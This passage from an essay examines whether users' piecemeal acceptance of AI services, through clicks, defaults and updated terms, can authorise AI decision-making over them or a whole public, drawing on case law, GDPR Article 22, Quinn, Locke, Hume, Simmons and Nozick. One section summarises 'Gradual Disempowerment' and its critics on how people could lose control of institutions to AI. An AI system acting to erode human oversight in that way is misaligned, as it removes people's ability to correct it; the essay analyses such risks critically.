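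Courts have limited these clauses. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), a telephone company posted new terms on its website, including an arbitration clause, and a customer kept using the service for four years without knowing about them. The Ninth Circuit held that the terms did not bind him, because people have no duty to check regularly whether the other side has changed a contract.

*In re Zappos* (2012) went further. Thieves had stolen customer data from Zappos, an online shoe shop with more than 24 million customers. When customers sued, the company relied on an arbitration clause in its terms of use. A federal judge in Nevada refused to enforce the clause, partly because the terms were a browsewrap that the customers had never accepted. He also held that Zappos had not bound itself to arbitrate, since it had reserved the right to change the terms at any time and could drop arbitration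 whenever it chose while still holding customers to it.

That was the decision of a single trial court, and other courts have upheld modification clauses where the firm gave fair notice and applied the change only to the future. But the second reason is useful outside arbitration. If a clause let the agent's maker turn its product into anything at all, it would be hard to say what Irene had agreed to when she accepted the clause. People can agree to a procedure for making changes, as members of a tennis club do when they let a committee set the fees. But the members understand this as a power to run a tennis club, so their agreement would not allow the committee to start managing their savings.

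The Federal Trade Commission warned in February 2024 that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using customers' data more freely, for instance to train AI, and tells them only through a surreptitious, retroactive change to its terms. The agency cited a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading course. The company had promised not to share customers' information, then rewrote its policy and rented the information out.

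The warning concerns secrecy and changes to data that a firm already holds. It does not cover a provider that openly announces each new function and applies it only from then on. Irene's purchasing agent may have developed this way, with an honest email before every update. It began choosing brands in the third year and shops in the fourth, and in the fifth it stopped asking before it paid. She read each email, thought the change was minor and kept using the agent. A regulator would find no fraud here, and a court might well treat each change as accepted.

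### Reasonable steps to an unwanted place

In "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" (1966), the American economist Alfred Kahn described how choices like these can go wrong. His example was the passenger railway serving Ithaca, New York. Travellers usually preferred to drive or fly, and took the train mainly in bad weather. Each choice was sensible, but together they left the railway with too little income. It stopped carrying passengers, and the town lost its one reliable connection in bad weather. The travellers might gladly have paid something to keep the line open, but they were only deciding how to make their next trip.

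Each of Kahn's travellers controlled only a small part of the outcome. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) gives all the choices to one person. A man wears a device that sends an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000, starting at 0. Each week he can stay at his current setting or receive 10,000 dollars for moving up by one, but he can never move down. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000. Yet at 1,000 he would be in such pain that he would give back all 10 million dollars to return to 0.

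Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), a popular retelling, points out that the self-torturer can try the settings on the first day, so he knows from the start that the highest is intolerable. It also quotes Quinn's remark that "most of us are like him in one way or another".

Philosophers disagree about where his mistake lies. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2011) argues that neighbouring settings cannot all feel identical, because then the last would feel the same as the first, so some steps must make him slightly worse off even though he cannot detect it. Quinn's solution was for him to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will look better when he gets there. On either view, somebody can make a long run of choices that each seem right at the time and end up where he never wanted to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of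 Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a related case, in which the options are hard to compare and a person drifts into an outcome worse than one he could have had.

This case is a demanding test of the third premise. The self-torturer understands each step better than Irene understood any of hers, nobody presses him, and all the steps concern one device. Even so, his thousand acceptances do not show that he wanted, or would endorse, the position he ends in. They may well show that he permitted it, since he said yes every week, knew where the dial led, and could hardly accuse the person paying him of acting without his agreement. So permissions can add up in a case like his even when preferences do not, but they do so because he knew all the steps and how they combined, which Irene did not.

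He keeps going partly because he judges each step from where he has already arrived. At setting 600 he compares 601 with 600, and no longer with the painless life at 0. Irene does the same with her purchasing agent. By the fifth year, the agent already chooses the shop, so letting it also pay without asking seems a small change. In the second year, she would have compared the same arrangement with doing her own shopping. Defaults can shift people's reference points in this way, and so can each update they accept.

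The alternatives may also disappear in the meantime. Once enough customers use the bank's AI adviser, the bank can close the desk where a person answers questions. Like the travellers in Ithaca, a customer who then wants to go back to the earlier option finds it gone. Her next acceptance means less, because her only alternative is no advice.

A long record of acceptances can be misleading. Suppose a user accepts 20 changes, and there is a 90% chance for each that she would endorse it after careful thought. On average, she would endorse 18 of them. If the chances are independent, the probability that she would endorse all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. For a 50% chance that she would endorse all 20, the chance for each change would have to be nearly 97%. With six acceptances, as in Irene's case, a 90% chance for each gives about a 53% chance that she would endorse all six.

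Independence is a strong assumption. Somebody who likes new technology will tend to approve of one change after another, and if the same things decided her view of every change, the probability that she approves of all 20 could be as high as 90%. It could also be far below 12%, if disliking one change made her more likely to approve of the rest. A person can also be content with an arrangement overall without loving every part of it. The calculation supports only the modest point that a perfect record of acceptance is no sign of wholehearted approval, because the provider's log will show 20 acceptances out of 20 whether or not she would stand by all of them.

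### The person who watches and goes on

The best reply on the councillor's behalf is that adults can predict where a pattern is leading. By the time Irene's employer introduced the scheduler, she had already seen her email assistant and her purchasing agent move from suggesting to deciding, so she could have predicted that the scheduler would do the same. On this view, someone who sees a pattern forming and carries on cannot later insist that each step was small and that she never considered the total.

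Moral philosophy gives this some support. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, asks how an act can be wrong if its effect is too slight for anyone to notice. He notes that when one person repeats such an act, others can judge the pattern. A single short pleasure drive may do no detectable harm, but it makes sense to criticise the driver for a year's emissions. He also tentatively suggests that an act can be wrong because of what it might cause together with other acts, so people have to look ahead.

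Spiekermann is writing about harm to others, whereas Irene has mostly harmed herself, if anyone. But it seems fair to expect her to look ahead too. If she let the agent choose brands, then shops, then payment, and saw what was happening, she should bear the cost when it buys too much detergent. Her knowledge may even mean that her later acceptances covered more. On Tilton and Ichikawa's account, shared expectations help determine what consent covers, and by the fifth year both she and the agent's maker expected the agent to keep taking over more of the work.

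The reply is weaker where she could not have stopped. Watching counts against her only if she could see the pattern, had a tolerable way out, and had some chance of changing the outcome by taking it. These conditions hold for the purchasing agent and, once she knew about the switch, for the email assistant. They hold much less for the bank, and hardly at all for the scheduler or the rent form, where seeing the trend sooner would not have helped her change it. She could observe each system separately, but she could not have foreseen the events of March in the sixth year, which surprised the providers as well.

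Even where the reply succeeds, it shows only that Irene is partly responsible for the outcome, not that she authorised it. If a man leaves his bicycle unlocked outside a station where thieves work every day, he is partly to blame for losing it, and his insurer may refuse to pay. The thief still has no right to the bicycle, and the man may take it back if he finds it. Responsibility helps settle who should bear the loss or the blame for something that has happened, whereas authorisation gives somebody a right to act, which may continue into the future.

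Irene can therefore owe the shop for the detergent and still cancel the agent tomorrow without wronging its maker. She may also deserve some blame for not complaining until the sixth year, and her neighbours may be right to tell her so. But the councillor cannot treat that blame as permission for the six systems to go on running her life. He would need evidence that she gave that permission, and his record shows only that she clicked to accept, or did not object to, smaller things.

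## From using an AI service to being subject to its decisions

A driver who asks a navigation app for a route is using a service, and she can ignore the answer. If her insurer buys the app's record of her speed and doubles her premium, she is subject to a decision, and she has to pay, find another insurer or stop driving. The councillor's fourth premise is that agreeing to a service includes agreeing to any authority it later exercises. Whether this is plausible depends on how a system goes from serving people to exercising authority over them, and on whether anybody asks Irene to agree to the change.

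### Five steps from advice to a binding decision

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. An organisation can move from one to the next mostly by changing its office routines. Irene's insurer, for example, might do it as follows.

| Step | What changes at the insurer | Who gets a say |
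|---|---|---|
| The system advises | It rates each claim, and a claims officer decides | The officers, during a trial |
| Its advice becomes the default | The officer's screen opens with "refuse" already selected for low-rated claims | Nobody outside the software team |
| Overriding it needs a reason | An officer who changes the answer must justify it in writing, and her manager counts how often she does | Nobody outside management |
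| The means to override it disappear | The insurer does not replace two nurses who retire, and the remaining staff have 90 seconds per claim | The staff, about their workload |
| The decision binds | Refusal letters go out before any officer has seen the claim | Nobody, since the renewal form already mentions automated claims handling |

Each change has a sensible purpose. A pre-selected answer saves time on routine claims, and a written reason guards against an officer who favours her friends. But Irene has no say in any of them. The phrase "automated claims handling" on the ninth page of her form would have been accurate at both the first step and the last, so she could not have learned from it which one the insurer had reached.

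At the third step, an officer risks more blame for overriding a good recommendation than for following a bad one, which she can blame on the system. If officers doubt one recommendation in ten but have time to justify changing only one in a hundred, the insurer's figures will show its staff agreeing with the system 99% of the time. In 2023 the American health news site STAT reported that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. The company said that the tool was a guide and did not make coverage decisions.

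Some evidence also supports the fourth step. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found growths in 22% of patients, compared with 28% before the centres introduced it. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop.

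Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, describes a similar sequence in public offices. A recommendation becomes the default and then the rule, until the official is an "impotent clerk" who rarely overrides the machine, partly because the institution discourages it and partly because he has forgotten how. Sorota thinks democracies are susceptible to this because they already run on a "paradigm of deference", in which citizens vote every few years and leave most decisions to officials and experts. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) goes further and predicts that once machines make important decisions, institutions will start to resist human decisions as slower and worse.

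These are forecasts, and deference is often sensible. Sorota is happy to leave neurosurgery to neurosurgeons. But a patient can question her surgeon, and a medical board can revoke the surgeon's license. By the fifth step, Irene cannot question anyone at the insurer who knows why it refused her claim.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) describes how the Dutch tax authority for several years applied an anti-fraud policy based on a risk-detection algorithm, and wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 recipients as deliberate frauds. Dual nationality counted as a risk factor, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). When the algorithm gave a family a high score, an official reviewed the case by hand but,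 according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), received no information about the reasons for the score, and so had no means to disagree with it.

The consequences could be far out of proportion to the mistake. In 2010 Gerda Deceuninck declared an extra 30 minutes of childcare to make up for declaring too little in an earlier week. The tax office ruled that this was fraud and stopped all her benefits, as DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports. She and the man she later married struggled with debt and severe stress, and their children went into a foster home. The couple were still fighting to get them back in 2024.

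The tax authority did not start using its risk model until 2013, so the model can't explain how her case began. The official inquiries point to broader causes. The first reported in December 2020 that the way the allowance was run had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It also found that an innocent administrative error could trigger a fraud investigation, according to The Independent. The government resigned the following month. A second inquiry examined at least two decades of fraud policy. Its report, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), first concludes that bad choices in designing and applying legislation laid the basis for much of the misery. The committee also blamed the courts for offering no protection (NL Times, 2024).

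The inquiry's account suggests that people intervened a great deal, although Sorota writes that the Dutch government tracked benefits with "minimal human intervention". Politicians demanded toughness, legislators left officials little room for leniency, and judges upheld the results. The algorithm helped choose who would be subject to this treatment.

None of the parents had clicked to accept any of it. They had applied for an allowance the law entitled them to. Even if the application form had included a box like Irene's, saying "I agree to automated assessment", and every parent had ticked it, the authority would still have punished people for small errors and treated a second passport as suspicious. Ticking the box would not have given the parents what they needed, which was reasons they could answer and a court willing to listen.

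### Governing with AI

Other governments use AI in less brutal ways. Schneier and Sanders find it in all three branches of government. The agency that runs Medicare has started to reward vendors financially for using AI to quickly reject treatment requests that the agency considers wasteful. A Colombian judge used AI to help make a ruling in 2023, and in 2024 the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom began asking chatbots for a second opinion on what ordinary words in a statute mean. Judges may have no duty to disclose that they used AI in this way.

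Legislators use AI too. By late 2024, a fifth of staff in American state legislatures reported using it, and twice as many were considering it. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written. The council members whose votes made it law did not know this, because its sponsor told them only afterward. They had read the text, though, and the ordinance did only what the text stated.

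Most of these systems are at the first or second step, and Schneier and Sanders conclude that people are governed "with AI" and will not be fully governed by it soon. They think AI strengthens whoever uses it, whether for or against democratic purposes. *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, a critical response to their work, argues that officials also create and modify policy as they apply it to particular people. If this is right, a city that hands its rent applications to software changes its housing policy even if the council never votes on a new one. Like the tenants, their elected representatives may never have agreed to the change.

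### When institutions stop needing people

A system's authority can also grow because other ways of doing things disappear. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions through ordinary improvements in AI, without any machine seeking power. According to the paper, people keep institutions roughly in line with what they want through explicit acts, such as voting, striking or taking their custom elsewhere, and also because institutions need them. A government relies on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, some of whom might refuse an order, and a company relies on workers who spend their wages.

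Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. They compare the future they fear to rentier states, which live off oil or similar income and have less need to listen to their citizens. A state that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to educate its people or give in to their demands. Software that did the work of police officers would not refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

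The explicit controls would weaken at the same time. A strike achieves little if the employer can operate without the strikers, and consumers without wages have little spending to withhold. Voters could still elect politicians, but the politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass and what the existing law means. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also describes how people might keep formal authority after losing real influence. It adds that dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment, and that the loss of influence is permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining it.

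Leaving becomes harder as this goes on. A firm that insists on careful human oversight may lose business to a faster rival without it. Young people have little reason to train for work they expect software to take over, so fewer people can do it if somebody wants to go back. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that parts of culture might eventually be as hard to enter without AI as a courtroom is without a lawyer. Irene's employer could drop its scheduler fairly easily in the first month, but it might not be able to after ten years if there are no rota managers left in the trade.

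In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. People watch themselves lose power, and every feedback loop makes matters worse. Disruptive technology has often provoked organised opposition, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who demanded limits on AI in 2023. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths because their institutions differ, so he doubts that disempowerment would be global and uniform.

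This is a good objection to treating the outcome as likely. It is a weaker objection to the mechanism, since Jedlička admits that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived and describes how early technical choices can become hard to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but they think AI-assisted surveillance might let a state stop it early. Jedlička's point is also awkward for the councillor, because if some people strike or break machines, their conduct no longer looks like consent.

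A second critic accepts much of the mechanism but expects a different outcome. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, argues that if AI systems reliably do what people want, some people will stay in charge. Those who own capital would receive the income that workers lose, and those who run states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of danger. Most people could still lose power, but to other people. The author guesses that everyone losing power despite reliable AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by unreliable AI. *Also very rough response* answers that the scenario can happen without either, as long as "aligned" means only that an AI does roughly what its developer wants and approves of.

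The critic's version fits Irene's case better. Her insurer bought the claims system, sets its targets and keeps the money it saves. When the system refuses an operation, the insurer is exercising power over her through software, and calling this "AI authority" can obscure the insurer's role.

Another question in the same notes is whether handing decisions to well-behaved AI would be bad at all. People are selfish and often incompetent, and a better decision-maker might serve them well. As with fine print and defaults, these benefits may justify a system, but they don't show that anyone agreed to it.

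### Where consent can authorise a machine's decision

European law has one rule under which people can authorise a machine to make decisions about them. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable protections authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

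The rule would cover most of what Irene's systems do by the sixth year. Whether it covers the earlier steps depends on the word "solely". In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and lenders made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An insurer whose officers nearly always follow the rating might therefore fall under Article 22 well before it stops showing them the claims.

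Explicit consent requires an express statement, so a mention on the ninth page of a form would not be enough. Even with valid consent, or under the contract exception, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as medical records, need suitable protection and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

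This is the best legal model available for the fourth premise, but it works quite differently. A person who consents under Article 22 agrees to the automated decision itself, and her consent is not inferred from her use of the service. She can also still ask for a human to intervene, so her consent does not make the automated decision final.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has made such consent less important. It replaces Article 22 in British law and keeps the general restriction only for significant decisions that use sensitive data. For other significant decisions, organisations can rely on almost any legal ground without asking for explicit consent. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, which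 should stop organisations from escaping the rules by having someone approve decisions without considering them.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, which is not yet law, would make a smaller change. It would rewrite the right in Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. Irene's bank could then say that it needs an automated overdraft decision to perform its contract with her, even though its staff made these decisions until recently. Explicit consent would remain on the list, but the bank would have less reason to ask for it.

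### When the agent clicks "I agree"

In Irene's third year, her purchasing agent might start accepting terms on her behalf. It might find cheaper detergent at a new online shop, tick the box marked "I agree" and complete the order. The terms include an arbitration clause and enrol her in a monthly subscription, but Irene sees only the parcel that arrives.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each action. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An online shop's checkout is an electronic agent too, so a program buying from it could form a contract that no person on either side knew about. The Act's official comments compare the program to a tool, whose user is generally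 responsible for the results.

Section 14 leaves the content of the contract to the ordinary law, under which a term normally binds a customer only if she had reasonable notice of it. That test is hard to apply to software. Courts have refused to enforce terms because the print was small and grey, but an agent reads grey text as easily as black. If the agent's reading counts as Irene's, she would have had better notice of the subscription than any customer who shops for herself, even though she knew nothing about it.

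Under the usual law of agency, what a human agent learns on the job often counts as known to the person who hired him. But the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) holds that a computer program cannot be an agent in that sense. Courts have sometimes looked for a person's knowledge instead. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the Second Circuit bound a company to terms that its software robots received every day, because the company admitted knowing about them. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over automated currency trades, Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. That test worked because the program always did what its code dictated. Nobody who helped build Irene's agent had the detergent shop's terms in mind.

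In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt doubts that the incentives, monitoring and penalties people use to keep human agents loyal will work on AI agents. AI agents' decisions are hard to interpret, and their speed and scale make them hard to supervise. Providers can reduce the problem by building in pauses. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said that the agent would ask for permission before consequential actions such as purchases. But if the agent asked Irene to approve a nine-dollar order without mentioning the subscription, she would still learn little about it.

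Irene should still pay for the detergent, since the shop could not have known she would object. But the councillor's argument now depends on treating an acceptance she did not make as her agreement to whatever the shop does under its terms. If the shop's own software later bans her for returning too many parcels, she will learn that her agent had accepted for her both the rule on returns and the software's authority to apply it.

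### Whether people hand over judgement knowingly

Some people want an AI system to decide for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and another rated the rest for three risks: that the chatbot might leave the user with false beliefs, that the user might leave moral judgements to it, and that the user might let it take over actions that depend on personal values, such as ending a relationship. The researchers mainly rated the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values.

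Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software. Clear signs that the harm had happened were rarer, at 0.048% for false beliefs and 0.018% for actions out of line with the user's values.

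Users seem to have delegated to Claude willingly. In the conversations that raised concern, they had usually asked for what they got, such as a judgment on whether they were wrong or a text to send back, and many appeared to send Claude's words unchanged. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe risks got more approval than average.

Approval ratings were well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, and some of these users wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". But ratings were above average where users had adopted false beliefs, which suggests that many had not noticed. People can't knowingly accept an influence they are unaware of, so high approval is weak evidence of informed consent in the cases that matter most.

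The study has clear limits. Anthropic was examining its own product, and the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow what people did afterwards. The classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Among conversations that users rated, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people giving ratings may also have changed. All of these users were also free to leave the conversation, unlike an applicant whose ability to pay rent depends on an AI system's decision.

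Sharma and colleagues also argue that deferring to an AI is not in itself disempowering. Adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them, and someone who can no longer navigate by the stars has lost little if she has GPS. Most everyday use of AI is probably of this kind, since people know roughly what the tool does, find it useful, and could stop using it. Irene used her email assistant this way in its first year, and it would be patronising to describe her as its subject.

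Informed, reversible use can include handing over serious decisions. Many people with type 1 diabetes wear an insulin pump that adjusts their dose every few minutes without needing their approval. A mistake could put them in hospital, so the stakes are higher than in anything Irene's purchasing agent does. But a nurse trains the patient before she starts, the pump shows her what it is doing, and she can switch it to manual and dose herself. She was asked whether to let a machine decide, and she agreed. Her agreement covers only her own treatment, so it would not allow her health service to use the same software to decide which other patients get a pump.

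## Whether customers' acceptance can authorise a government

The councillor's fifth premise is that acceptance by enough users authorises rule over a whole public, including people who use none of the services. Very few citizens have ever expressly agreed to obey a government, so philosophers who wanted government to rest on consent looked for it in ordinary conduct, much as the councillor finds it in clicks and untouched settings.

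### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

Locke held that only a person's own consent could subject him to a government. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he admitted that it was hard to say what counts as consent when a person has said nothing. He answered that anyone who enjoys any part of a country's territory tacitly consents to its laws, whether by owning land, lodging for a week or "barely travelling freely on the highway".

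The idea that someone consents to a government by travelling on its highways is less odd than it sounds, because, as Simmons (1979) points out in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, the traveller is also getting the protection of the police, the courts and the army. But if merely being in a country amounts to consent, even people who live under tyrants have consented. By the same reasoning, the Dutch parents whom the tax authority wrongly treated as frauds consented to that treatment when they applied for the childcare allowance.

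Locke's tacit consent also commits people to less than the councillor needs. The obligation "begins and ends with the enjoyment" of the land, so an owner who sells it is free to join another country. A foreigner can live under a country's laws all his life, and owe them obedience, without becoming a member of that society. Locke compared him to a guest who stays with a family and follows the rules of the house. Irene would be in the same position with her bank's adviser, and could end the arrangement by closing her account.

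The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), answered that conduct can imply consent only where a person thinks the matter depends on his choice. He argued that most people think they owe allegiance by birth, and that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages cannot freely choose to leave. Hume compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who does not consent to the captain's rule by staying, because he "must leap into the ocean, and perish, the moment he leaves her". Irene can easily stop using her email assistant, but when she needs help with her rent, her position is closer to that of the man on the ship.

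Hume also described something close to creeping consent. He thought early chieftains intervened only in particular emergencies, mostly by persuasion. Their help was useful, so they intervened more often, and people gradually fell into the habit of going along. Nobody had agreed to submit in general, and Hume thought this kind of consent too imperfect to support a regular government.

He also noticed that people come to accept rulers who seized power by force, but they do so because they think long possession has already given those rulers a right to rule. If Irene's neighbours accept AI decisions in the sixth year because they think somebody settled the matter long ago, their acceptance cannot have settled it.

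### When silence counts

Simmons agrees that silence can be real consent. In his example, the chairman of a company's board announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday and that attendance is mandatory, then asks for objections. The members say nothing, and so give him a right to move the meeting and take on an obligation to come. Simmons sets five conditions for counting silence as consent, and the table applies them to three of Irene's acceptances.

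| Condition | Email assistant, left on | Bank's adviser, "continued use" | Rent triage, compulsory tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows that the situation calls for her consent | No | Only if she read the email | Yes, though not what the system would do |
| She has a reasonable period in which to object, and knows how | No | No, except by leaving | No, the form accepts only a yes |
| She can tell when the period ends | No | No | No |
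| Objecting is reasonably easy | Yes, once she finds the switch | Doubtful, since she must move her account | No |
| Objecting would not cost her a great deal | Yes | Probably | No, she loses her chance of help |

Ticking the box is an act, so the middle conditions do not fit it neatly. The last two still matter for any consent said to be voluntary, and none of the three passes.

A better request could obtain valid consent. Suppose the city writes to every resident in November to say that software will decide applications for help with rent from January, but that anyone who replies by 31 December can have an official decide instead, on equal terms. If residents read and understand the letter and don't reply, they have consented, but only for themselves. The residents who reply have refused, and the city would need some other basis for letting software decide their applications.

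Some philosophers have proposed a similar choice for citizenship, with emigration as the way to refuse. Joseph Tussman argued that a choice can be voluntary even when the alternative is unpleasant. Simmons replies that people cannot take along the things they value most, such as home, family and friends, so leaving may routinely require too great a sacrifice for staying to count as consent. Irene could escape the city's triage by moving to another city, but she would lose many of the same things.

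Davis (2017) defends Locke in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reading tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that a person has actually consented, which evidence can rebut. This seems a sensible way to treat quiet customers, but it does not help the councillor much, because Irene objected at a public meeting.

He could point out that Irene never agreed to the council either, whereas she did at least click to accept the purchasing agent. This is a fair comparison, and on consent alone the agent has the stronger claim. Simmons himself concludes that in most modern states consent binds only a small minority of citizens. But the council can base its claim to authority on elections, the statutes that created it and the courts that can overrule it, rather than on customers' acceptance. If these give it a right to govern, they do so without Irene's consent, and a software subscription provides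 none of them.

### Most customers are not all residents

People who sign up for the same chatbot have each made a contract with a firm, and no clause in it lets the other customers decide anything for them. The councillor might argue that he does not need Irene's consent because most people have accepted AI services, and a minority has to go along, as it does after an election. Locke believed in majority rule, but he thought every individual must first agree to join a community, and by joining agrees to let its majority decide. Simmons explains that this is how consent theorists could defend majority rule while insisting that nobody becomes subject to a government except by personal consent. The chatbot's customers have not joined a community in this sense.

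It is also unclear what the majority has accepted. If 60% of a city's adults have accepted each of five AI services, and each acceptance is independent of the others, about 8% (0.6⁵) have accepted all five.

| What residents have accepted | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All five services | 7.8% | 7,776 |
| Some but not all | 91.2% | 91,200 |
| None | 1.0% | 1,024 |

An official could truthfully announce that every service has majority support and that 99% of residents have accepted AI, while a critic could truthfully say that more than nine in ten have not accepted the arrangement they live under. In practice, the acceptances would probably overlap more. If the same 60% accepted every service, a majority would have accepted the whole arrangement.

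But the overlap can also be zero. Suppose three residents each accept two of three services, and no two refuse the same one. Every service then has a two-thirds majority, but nobody has accepted all three. The separate totals don't show which case applies. Even the people who accepted all five services may never have accepted what the five do together, as Irene's record shows.

Some people subject to the system have not accepted any terms. Irene's neighbour Walter is 81 and has no smartphone. He applies for help with his rent on paper, and a clerk types his answers into the same system that ranked Irene. The software then decides whether an official reads his application. His neighbours' clicks cannot have given the city his permission, and if those clicks led the city to close its advice desk, they have left him worse off.

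Children are in a similar position. Locke insisted that a father's agreement to a government cannot bind his son, who is free to choose for himself once he is an adult. A girl who is twelve when Irene complains will be looking for her first job six years later, perhaps in a city where every large employer uses an AI scheduler. Her parents' generation may have clicked to accept all of these systems, but by Locke's standard their acceptance does not bind her.

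### Nozick's protection firms

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the closest precedent for a government formed through purchases. Nozick, an American libertarian, wanted to answer anarchists who hold that every state violates people's rights. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, his argument begins with people who have no government but have natural rights, including a right to punish those who wrong them.

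1. Some people behave badly, so others buy protection from private agencies.
2. In each territory, one agency comes to dominate.
3. The dominant agency forbids outsiders, whom Nozick calls independents, to punish its clients by methods it considers unreliable. It now has a monopoly on force but protects only those who pay. Nozick calls this an ultraminimal state.
4. The ban leaves the independents exposed, so the agency owes them compensation. The cheapest form is to protect them too, at its clients' expense. The agency has become a minimal state.

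Nozick claimed that this result could come about without anyone intending it or violating anyone's rights. He called this an "invisible hand" explanation, after the idea that self-interested trades can produce an order nobody designed. In his account, no social contract is necessary because people can gain the same things through "separate bilateral agreements".

AI services are similar in that customers sign up one at a time, a provider comes to dominate, and those who stayed out have to deal with it anyway. But Nozick insisted that the agency acquires no special rights and can use only those its clients already had as individuals. Irene can let an agent spend her money because the money is hers. She has no right to decide whether Walter gets help with his rent, so neither she nor ten million users like her could give that right to the triage system.

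The economist Murray Rothbard attacked nearly every step of Nozick's argument in a chapter that Mises Daily reprinted as *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*. He doubted that one agency would come to dominate, since the United States had more than 23,000 professional arbitrators and no sign of a monopoly among them. He also argued that actual states began in conquest, so Nozick's account could justify only a state that had really grown as Nozick described. He added that even such a state could not bind later generations, because people cannot sign away their own rights for ever, let alone their descendants'.

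Rothbard's most useful objection here comes from another libertarian, Roy Childs. When an agency outlaws its rivals, no invisible hand is at work, because the agency has taken "a conscious, highly visible decision". The same is true of Irene's city. Perhaps nobody planned for six systems to run her life, but somebody at the city decided that the form would not submit without a tick, and somebody decided that officials would not read low-ranked applications. Residents can ask who made these decisions and why, but this is harder when the result is called an accident or the sum of everyone's choices.

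Compensation is the other weak point in Nozick's argument. Rothbard thought that paying a victim afterwards remedies a wrong but never justifies committing it. Childs added that Nozick offers people who want no state "nothing less than the State" as compensation, and that they cannot refuse it.

Varden (2009), in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, presents the problem as a dilemma. Some independents may have perfectly reliable ways of establishing guilt. If the agency bans these as well, it takes a right from people who pose no risk, on the ground that others do, and then "compensates" them by letting them use its own procedures, which is what it wanted them to do. If it bans only unreliable methods, it owes no compensation, because nobody had a right to use those methods, and Nozick has no argument for the last step.

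On the first reading, Varden adds, a person with a complaint against one of the agency's clients has to prove it to the agency, by the agency's rules, so might replaces right. An insurer would do something similar if it replaced its appeals office with free use of its own AI complaints system. To solve this problem, Varden gives up the idea that individuals have a natural right to punish, and argues that only a state can enforce people's rights without wronging anyone. That would be a case for public authority that does not depend on consent, but a dominant firm could not easily use it, because a firm acts for its owners and customers.

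Even if every step had been free of wrongdoing, it would not follow that the agency has a right to rule. Varden reports that Simmons distinguishes justifying a state, which means showing that it is a morally acceptable and sensible arrangement, from legitimating it, which means showing how it came to have its power over particular people. For Simmons, legitimating a state requires those people's actual consent.

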